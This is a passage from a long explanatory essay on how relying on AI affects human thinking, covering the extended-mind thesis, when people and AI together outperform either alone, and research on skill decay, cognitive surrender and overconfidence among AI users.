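The long history of tools shows that depending on one is not in itself a decline, but not that every new tool is harmless. *The extended hollowed mind* accepts the comparison between AI and earlier tools when people hand over routine procedures or the retrieval of facts, which is often sensible. It rejects the comparison for synthesis, argument and evaluation, because language models can now do these directly and users can skip the effort that builds those abilities. People can use a phone well without remembering numbers,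 but they need some skill of their own to catch an AI's errors, as Tsim and colleagues argued about medical trainees.

### A chatbot against the conditions

A chatbot on a phone meets the availability criterion fairly well, at least for someone who consults it before answering almost any question. Someone who opens it once a week is not like Otto, even if they could use it at any time. Otto also controls his notebook, whereas a company can alter a chatbot, raise its price or withdraw it.

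Access is mostly easy as well. Typing a question is slower than remembering, but Clark and Chalmers don't think speed is essential. They imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and say she still believes what she can retrieve. They would be more reluctant to say so if she had to struggle and got mixed results, as some people do with chatbots.

The main difficulty is endorsement. Clark ruled out Google on a mobile phone because users don't accept its results automatically. Otto can trust his notebook because he wrote it, but a chatbot composes its answer on the spot, so the user has never endorsed it before, and it may be wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended", because people ought to check a language model's output, whereas Otto does not fact-check his notebook.

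A user who checks nothing meets the condition, and people do often accept wrong answers from AI. The chatbot's errors would then become that user's own beliefs, just as a mistaken notebook entry made Twin Otto believe the museum was on 51st Street. Oddly, a careful user, who probably gets more out of the chatbot, would have a less extended mind.

Clark's conditions leave some room for doubt, because he asks only for the kind of trust people give a clear memory, which they sometimes question. Clark and Chalmers also allow that other people can extend someone's mind in a particular domain, as a waiter might by remembering a regular customer's favorite meals. Someone who has found a chatbot dependable on spelling but not on case law could therefore accept its spelling automatically and still check what it says about the law. A chatbot that only looked things up in the user's own notes would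 come closest to Otto's notebook.

Clark and Chalmers designed the conditions for stored beliefs, however, and people mostly use chatbots to compose new text. For a process such as drafting, the relevant test is the parity principle. Drafting a paragraph in one's head is thinking, so the chatbot's drafting might count too. Whether it would be the *user's* thinking is less clear, since the user may not know what the next sentence will be. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coins the word "midtended" for this hybrid process, which it places between creation that a person directs from within and the extended processes of the older theory.

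It may also matter who starts the process. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) asked whether a language model could have an extended memory of its own. They connected one to a database of 58 of Clark's publications and concluded that the database did not count as one. They noted that Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas a separate program looked things up for the model. By that standard, someone who asks a chatbot a question is more like Otto than someone whose software offers suggestions unasked.

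### AI extenders

In 2019, Hernández-Orallo and Vold proposed a category that fits careful users better, the cognitive extender. This is an external element, physical or virtual, that works closely enough with a person's thinking to enable or improve it, and all of its positive effect, or more, is lost when it is absent. An AI extender is one that uses AI. They write A[E] for a person A extended by E and A[∅] for the same person without it, so assisted performance is that of A[E] and unassisted performance is that of A[∅].

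Their example is translation. Somebody who puts a whole novel through a translation program has outsourced the work. Somebody who studies the program's output and learns to translate better has internalised it, which is close to Carter and Nielsen's cognitive transformation. In extension, which lies between the two, a person who knows a little of both languages uses the program regularly, learns where it fails and corrects sentences that make no sense.

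Hernández-Orallo and Vold require an extender to be constantly present, highly accessible and reliable. They don't list automatic endorsement, and they give no argument for leaving it out. In the translation example, the combination works partly because the person checks the output, which is why *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers their account.

But their definition of an extender includes dependence. A tool that leaves its users better off after they stop using it, as the abacus does, is not an extender, so an extender's skilling effect can be zero at best. When removing an extender takes away more than the extender added, they call this atrophy. In the invented office example, the atrophy is the 11-point loss that the skilling effect measured.

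They expect atrophy because people tend to save mental effort when they can, and that atrophy becomes dangerous when the extender fails or somebody removes it. Dependence also gives power to whoever controls the tool, and they argue that nobody should lose part of an extended mind because they can no longer afford it. Manipulation is a risk because an AI extender, unlike a notebook, can build a detailed model of its user, which could be used for surveillance or to steer the user's decisions as well as to help. They also worry that companies will evade rules against autonomous systems by putting a human in front of the machine and leaving that person with the responsibility.

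Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend building extenders so that people can stop using them without being disabled by the loss. They also want certifiers to examine how an extender performs in use and, above all, what happens when it changes or stops working, which would mean testing people without it.

### What remains to be measured

If the thesis is true and the office workers' AI is part of their minds, the drop in their scores on the day the AI fails is more like the effect of an injury than evidence of what they could really do all along. But they still do worse that day than the group that never used AI, and counting the AI as part of their minds doesn't make them any better at working without it. If the thesis is false, the AI is only a tool, but it raises their scores just as much.

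Whether an AI system can be part of a person's mind matters more for what people owe one another than for measuring how AI affects their work. The answer bears on whether an employer who withdraws an AI assistant has harmed the staff or only inconvenienced them, and on what an examiner may fairly take away from a candidate. It doesn't establish whether a month with a chatbot makes someone a worse writer, or whether the writer and the chatbot together produce better work than either would alone.

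## When a person with AI does better than either alone

A person and an AI have complementarity, which many researchers call synergy, when they do better together than either does alone. If all that matters is the finished text, a writer should work with a chatbot only when the pair meets this test. It is a stricter test than whether AI helps the person. Suppose a doctor gets 70 percent of diagnoses right, an AI gets 90 percent, and the doctor using the AI gets 80 percent. The AI has helped the doctor, but the AI alone would have got more diagnoses right. Complementarity describes only performance with AI, so a pair could have it while the person's unassisted skill was falling.

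### The arithmetic of correcting an AI

Take a user who starts from the AI's answer and either keeps it or changes it. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *f* the share of its wrong answers that the user fixes, and *s* the share of its right answers that the user spoils. The pair's score is the right answers the user leaves alone plus the wrong ones the user fixes:

pair = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

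The pair beats the AI when this is larger than *a*, which simplifies to:

(1 − *a*)*f* > *as*

To do better than the AI alone, the user must fix more of its answers than they spoil. This is harder than it sounds, because a good AI gives far more right answers than wrong ones, so the user has far more chances to spoil an answer than to fix one. Suppose a user fixes 30 percent of the wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of the right ones. This user seems to have decent judgement, since they are six times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers.

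| AI alone | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Pair | The user helps only by spoiling less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 75.5% | 12.9% of right answers |
| 90% | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 88.5% | 3.3% of right answers |
| 98% | 6 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 93.7% | 0.6% of right answers |

The break-even point is *a* = *f*/(*f* + *s*), or about 86 percent for this user. The user improves the results of an AI less accurate than that but worsens those of a more accurate one. Even with a 70 percent accurate AI, the pair scores 75.5 percent, which beats both only if the user would score lower than that alone.

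Even a user who never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one would raise the 90 percent AI's accuracy by only 3 percentage points and the 98 percent AI's by 0.6. Those gains might be well worth having where an error can kill someone, but there is less room for improvement as the AI gets better.

In practice *f* and *s* won't stay constant. People may learn to overrule a better AI less often, which would lower *s*, but they may also stop checking its work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes recruiters who read CVs less carefully when they had a better AI, and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately flawed. It also reports that radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when they were given wrong suggestions they believed came from an AI.

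### When the person answers first

In many clinics the doctor forms a view before seeing the AI's. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when this arrangement does better than either alone on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a lesion. Assume that when doctor and AI agree, their shared answer stands. When they disagree, the doctor must be right more than half the time in cases where the final decision goes with the doctor, and the AI must be right more than half the time in cases where it goes with the AI. If the AI is the more accurate of the two overall, the only requirement is that the doctor's overrides are right more than half the time.

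They also cite a proof that complementarity is generally impossible for any rule that uses only the overall accuracy of each side. Someone who knows only that the AI is right more often than they are should follow it every time, and will then do exactly as well as the AI. To do better, they need some sign that the AI is wrong in a particular case.

Campagner and colleagues checked the theory against seven sets of clinical decisions, five of which used a simulated AI. In three of the seven, people with AI did better than either alone. In a study of knee scans, radiologists using AI were right in 203 of the 306 cases that the AI got wrong, or about two-thirds. But they were wrong in 249 of the 1,242 cases it got right, or about 20 percent, and so did worse overall than the AI alone. Endoscopists examining growths in the bowel were right in a smaller share of the cases the AI got wrong, 42 percent,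 but they were wrong in only 5.5 percent of the cases it got right. Together, they and the AI did better than either alone.

In all four failures, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who deferred to it too little, at least on average. In the knee study, radiologists stuck to a wrong answer 238 times when the AI was correct, and gave up a right answer only 21 times when it was incorrect. The other three failures have the same imbalance. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the four failures a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts fit too little deference better.

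### The average result across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known attempt to find out how often a person with AI does better than either alone, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

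People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The loss came from decision tasks, in which people choose among set options (*g* = −0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, showed a gain (*g* = 0.19). That gain could be chance, because only 34 of the 370 measurements came from creation tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks are easier to divide, because the person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice.

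Which partner was stronger mattered even more. The pair beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection shows both outcomes with the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews but better at identifying birds, and the pair beat both only on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but some of the effect would occur anyway because a weaker AI leaves more errors to fix.

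*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also describes a trial of diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Access to the model barely raised physicians' scores, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than they did.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 92% | 76% | *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* |
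| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | Campagner and colleagues |
| Bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | Campagner and colleagues |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | Campagner and colleagues |
| Bird species | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |

In these six examples, a person working with AI did better than either alone only where people alone were at least slightly better than the AI. The examples are not a random sample.

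Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were simple classifiers that issued a verdict, rather than chatbots that can discuss a case. The same team has since built a replacement, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI. Its AI agents run on a schedule to search for new experiments, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

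The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI alone. Without the outliers, it shrinks to −0.20. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so many of the models tested must be much less capable than those people use now. Judging by the arithmetic, newer models would increase the shortfall in tasks where a person only checks the AI's answer.

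Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The earlier analysis had only three experiments with such a planned division, too few to show whether it helped. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the new result as a hypothesis to test, because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways and because the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

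Another way to combine people and machines is to pool many answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases, which found that mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals alone or AI alone. People and models made different errors, which cancelled out. Adding one AI model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, improved the diagnoses, though mixtures of several people and several models did best. Pooling answers in this way is different from one doctor asking one chatbot.

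### Human-computer chess teams

Chess has the longest record of how a person and a computer perform together as the computer improves. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov explained the draw by saying that the computers had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

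In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Strong players with ordinary laptops beat Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs running three computers won the event, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at making the programs look deeply into positions, which he thought outweighed the grandmasters' better understanding of chess.

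People who wanted to show that humans and AI belong together told the story of freestyle chess for years, often without adding that chess programs kept improving and the person's contribution shrank. No single match marks when that contribution reached zero. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had written admiringly about freestyle teams, suggested in 2013 that that point might be near. By the late 2010s, a person who overruled a top program was much more likely to spoil a good move than to fix a bad one. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow computers, the leading players now draw nearly all their games.

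So the advantage lasted perhaps 15 or 20 years from Deep Blue's victory. But chess is a hard case for augmentation, because every move is a choice from a short list, the goal never changes, and a computer can learn what works by playing millions of games against itself.

### Breast cancer screening

A Swedish mammography trial is among the best field evidence that AI can improve expert work. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*). In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, AI was used to choose whether one or two radiologists read each scan and to help them detect cancers.

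Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and both kinds of screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening is appreciably worse on this measure, and it showed that it is not, but it leaves open whether it is better.

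In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez treats the 12 percent as a clinically relevant improvement, a stronger claim than the figures support. He has better support for stressing the 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading workload, and for warning that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of machine, with radiologists of moderate to high experience.

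The trial didn't leave any scans to the AI alone, so it can't show complementarity. It does show that radiologists and an AI can do better than two radiologists, with much less human work. The design is consistent with what the *AutoAnalysis* results suggest, because the AI and the radiologists had partly different jobs, with the AI deciding where to direct the radiologists' attention.

### Programmers who felt faster

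In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers. According to the abstract, quoted in *The effect of AI tools on coding* on the linguistics blog Language Log, they completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

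The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Those ten took 18 percent less time with AI, and the newcomers 4 percent less, but both margins of error include no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the trial missed some of the tasks that AI speeds up most. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

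The warning about self-reports has held up. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the typical respondent reported a threefold increase in speed. Typical estimates of the increase in the *value* of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an unnecessary interactive chart. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked into seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain. It could inspect the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

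### From more code to more software

Studies that count output avoid the problem of self-reports, but researchers have to choose what to count. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked in June 2025 for output to double within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. The company doubled its output in ten months, with the average active developer going from 21 pull requests a month to 44.

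The typical pull request got bigger, which suggests that developers weren't splitting work into smaller pieces to hit the target. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 1.46 times to AI after allowing for other changes at the company in the same months. The size of that gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

With more code to review, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But that measure would miss code that works today and will be very hard to maintain in three years.

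Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same problem among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active people a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work unattended, made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects. But they put out only 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that people can install. The number of new apps in the big online stores also grew, but total use of new apps did not.

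Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage of production needs both the output of the stage before and some human effort. How far extra output can make up for scarce effort depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version with one stage shows what that implies. Let *A* be the code that AI helps produce and *H* the human effort of reviewing and releasing it, and give them equal weight (an invented choice):

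output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If *A* and *H* both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. The first doubling therefore provides about four-fifths of the possible gain from more code. After that, only increasing human effort, or reducing the need for it, makes much difference.

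None of these programming studies tests whether a person with AI does better than either alone, because none had an AI do the same jobs by itself. They do measure how much of a gain in one task carries through to the end of the process, and in software only a modest fraction has so far.

### Whether the person becomes the bottleneck

Some people conclude from this that augmentation is temporary. They argue that as AI improves, the person adds less and less and eventually only slows it down. Licklider expected something similar in 1960, and it happened in chess.

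The argument confuses two ways a person can be a bottleneck. In the calculation about corrections, the person makes the result worse by spoiling good answers, and the remedy is to stop asking them. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the person is slow but necessary. Human effort limits everything else, so an extra hour of it becomes *more* valuable as the AI improves, until a machine can do the person's stage too. At the company He and colleagues studied, both may have been happening. Reviewers could not keep up, and the company let AI take over much of the reviewing.

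Mathematics is a good example for the objection. When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to read it through to know it is correct. People are also doing less of the work of finding proofs. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recounts that in 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, but they needed days of computing, and experts had to translate the problems into formal language. A year later another of the company's systems reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language, within the time limit for human contestants.

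Formal proofs don't need human review, the stage that limits programmers. The person still chooses the problem and perhaps steers the AI towards a proof. Olympiad problems come ready-made, so they can't show how much either contribution is worth.

People have done better than AI on longer projects, at least until recently. The same review reports a 2025 comparison in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when each had two hours for a task, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI when each had 32 hours. That lead may not have lasted, because the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months, according to the review.

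It can also be hard to judge whether the result is right. The review cites a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that language models' stated confidence was mostly between 80 and 100 percent, whether or not their answers were right. When a model can't detect its own error and no program can check the answer, the person is the last check. But keeping a person for this purpose helps only if they can recognize a wrong answer, and the clinicians in the knee study often couldn't.

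The objection therefore seems right about tasks where the AI is already stronger and something other than a person can easily check the answer. Chess met both conditions years ago, and proving theorems increasingly does. The objection is less certain for open-ended work, where someone has to decide what is worth doing and whether the result is good. The boundary between these kinds of work is moving quickly, and a person who stays useful by catching errors will have to catch subtler ones each year. In the arithmetic, *f* has to stay high as the errors get harder to see. That depends on the person's skill, which using the tool may change.

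## How relying on a tool can weaken ability

Relying on an AI could weaken people's skills in several ways. They may practise too little, make less effort to remember, give up sooner, stop checking answers, or not notice that they have got worse. These problems have different remedies. An accountant who has done too little work unaided needs practice, but one who has stopped checking the AI's figures may not have lost any skill.

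### Lost practice

When an AI does a task, the user doesn't practise it, and skills fade with disuse. This should happen with any tool that takes over a whole task, whatever the user thinks of the tool. The loss should grow over time and affect only the parts of the work the person has stopped doing. Lost practice could not explain a decline if people who had delegated a task for a year could still do it as well as colleagues who had kept doing it.

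Psychologists have studied for decades how skills decline without use. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports, notes that earlier reviews linked longer disuse to greater loss, though mostly from studies of short gaps. One earlier review, of 53 articles, found almost no loss straight after training but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use, enough to move an average performer to roughly the 8th percentile of the original group. Losses were larger for mental tasks than for physical ones, which is a concern for AI users because they delegate mental work.

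Those figures come from people who stopped using a skill altogether, and the 2025 meta-analysis covers only skills with a physical component. Neither measures how fast someone who still writes half of their own reports loses the skill.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lost practice does the most harm when people are left with only the hardest cases. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how this happens in industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

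An experienced operator can adjust an industrial process smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots the target in one direction and then the other. After a long period of only watching automation run the plant, the experienced operator may control it like a beginner. But operators take over only when something is already wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

Knowledge also depends on use. People most easily recall what they use often, and operators learn how an industrial plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. This concern anticipated what is now called never-skilling, in which people fail to develop a skill in the first place.

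Watching the machine is no easier. Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happens. And if a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is badly placed to judge those decisions.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The last irony she described is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

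The paper is a short argument with few measurements, and later research on pilots has tested parts of it. Whether the argument applies to AI depends on whether routine cases prepare people for hard ones. In a plant they probably do, because the operator controls the same process in both. A lawyer may learn much less about an unusual contract from drafting the hundredth standard one. If so, the lawyer would lose little skill by handing over the standard contracts, and could spend the time saved on the unusual ones.

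### A model of practice and decay

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turned the idea of lost practice into equations. They write θ for a person's skill at working alone, from 0 to 1, and *p* for the share of tasks the person delegates to an AI. A third number, Δ, sets how strong decay is compared with learning. If *p* stays fixed, then:

rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

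The first term in the square brackets is learning. It is larger when people do more of the tasks themselves and when they have more left to learn. The second term is decay, which is larger when they delegate more and have more skill to lose. The factor in front keeps θ between 0 and 1. Skill settles where learning and decay are equal:

θ* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*)

Suppose someone delegates half of their tasks and Δ is 2, the default in Huang and Vishnoi's diagrams. Learning is then 0.5(1 − θ), and decay is 2 × 0.5 × θ, or θ. The two are equal when θ is one-third.

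An expert who starts at a skill level of 0.8 has a learning term of 0.1 and a decay term of 0.8, so the expert's skill falls. A beginner who starts at 0.2 has a learning term of 0.4 and a decay term of 0.2, so the beginner's skill rises. Both end up at a skill level of one-third, though the beginner would see only progress.

| Share of tasks delegated | Skill settles at (Δ = 2) | Skill settles at (Δ = 0.2, an invented value) |
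|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 75% | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.36 |

If decay is weak, delegating half the work does fairly little harm. The harm therefore depends heavily on Δ, which Huang and Vishnoi did not estimate from real users. They explain how it could be estimated from records of what people delegate and occasional tests without AI.

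In their full model *p* also changes, because people delegate more when the AI's work is better than their own. Nearly everyone then drifts towards either full skill and no delegation or no skill and total delegation, rather than settling at a middling level of skill. Two people who start out almost alike can end up at opposite extremes. A more capable AI moves more people towards no skill and prolongs the period in which they seem better off using it. If the model is right, regular users should gradually split into two groups. A workforce that stayed in the middle for years would be evidence against it.

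Two of the model's assumptions may make delegation look worse than it is. One is that everyone eventually reaches perfect skill without AI, which real people don't. The other, in the main version, is that people learn nothing from work they delegate. When Huang and Vishnoi let people in the model learn by studying the AI's output, skill at the low end no longer fell to zero, but a low end remained.

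*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a similar model but concludes, more bleakly, that people whose capability has reached zero cannot regain it even if the AI is removed. This follows from an equation in which learning requires some existing skill, although in reality complete beginners do learn. In the same model, any capability above zero grows back once delegation stops, so the loss would usually be slow to reverse rather than permanent.

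### Remembering less and giving up sooner

Reliance on a tool may also reduce what people gain from tasks they still do themselves. Someone who expects to be able to look a fact up again may make less effort to remember it. To test whether the expectation has this effect, an experimenter could give everyone the same material and promise only some of them access to it later. If it does, those people should remember less of that material than the others, but no less of anything else.

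According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Risko and Gilbert's review found that offloading improves performance at the time but weakens later memory for the material offloaded. People also often offload because they misjudge their own abilities. The best-known experiments on how expecting later access to information affects memory were published by Sparrow and colleagues in 2011, but several attempts to replicate them have partly failed. The effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests.

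Instant answers might also make people less willing to struggle with a problem. They would then do badly alone because they gave up early, even if they still had the skill to solve it. Researchers could distinguish this from a loss of skill by recording how long people try, or by paying them to keep going. If former AI users persisted as long as everyone else and still made more mistakes, giving up early would not explain the difference.

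*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students are poor judges of how much they are learning, because work that feels easy also feels like learning. They may therefore give the highest ratings to the AI tutors that teach them least. The argument rests largely on older research into study habits, but randomised trials, including the one by Liu, Christian and colleagues, have since measured persistence directly.

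### Accepting answers without checking

People normally check their work when something feels difficult or doubtful. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how a quick, fluent answer from an AI can remove that feeling, especially for novices. When a person then adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They distinguish it from offloading, much as Kirschner distinguishes offloading from outsourcing.

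Three experiments with 1,372 people in all used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out what the ball costs. Many answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. In the earlier calculation about correcting an AI, *f* was therefore at most 0.2.

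The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per question. The third paid some people for right answers and told them after each question whether they had been right.

| Participants | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
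| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

For the second and third experiments, the last two columns cover only people who chose to use the chatbot at least twice, so the first experiment is the fairest comparison. Pay and feedback together more than doubled the share of its wrong answers that people rejected after consulting the chatbot, from 20 to 42 percent, but users still did far better when the chatbot was right.

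The 80 percent figure overstates how much judgement people gave up, because many would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. More than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong. The drop in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure. Following the chatbot was also reasonable on average. With its right and wrong trials weighted equally, people with access to it got about 51 percent correct, more than those without it, even though it was wrong about half the time.

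But people with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those working alone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports the effect in its title even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

Shaw and Nave measured reliance during a task, not whether people reasoned worse afterwards. Surrender could still lead to skill loss, because people who accept an answer at once practise neither solving the problem nor checking the solution. If so, scores on later tests without AI should fall most among people who accept the most answers this way. If they did as well as people who had checked every answer, surrender would cause errors without reducing skill.

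### Misjudging one's own ability

People who don't know that a skill is slipping have no reason to practise it. Misjudging their ability wouldn't weaken the skill by itself, but it could let losses from other causes continue. If this happens, people's estimates of what they can do alone should stay high while their unassisted scores fall.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. They got 12.98 right on average, compared with 9.45 for 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study. But they thought they had got 16.5 right. They were also almost as confident when they were wrong, averaging 77 out of 100, as when they were right, averaging 82.

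Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes published research consisting of two experiments with about 500 people. Half of them worked without AI, and the researchers offered extra pay for accurate self-assessment. Without AI, the weakest performers on such tests usually overestimate themselves and the strongest slightly underestimate themselves, which is called the Dunning-Kruger effect. With ChatGPT, people at every level of performance overestimated their scores. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI judged themselves slightly less accurately.

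Two other answers from the 246 participants suggest that they mainly overrated the AI. They guessed that ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 problems right, but it averaged 13.65. They estimated before the session that they could solve 11.64 problems without it, and afterwards they estimated 11.61. Both figures are above the earlier group's 9.45, so they may well have overrated their own ability too, but using ChatGPT did not increase their estimate. Fernandes and colleagues did not test the same people without AI, so their experiment can't show whether people notice a skill declining.

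### What surveys can and can't show

Surveys reach more people than most experiments and cover real work, but they are weak evidence that AI caused a decline in ability. Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of generative AI use from 319 knowledge workers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that workers with more confidence in the AI said they had done less critical thinking. Their answers describe effort on particular tasks and don't measure ability. Thinking less about a task that the AI does reliably may also be sensible.

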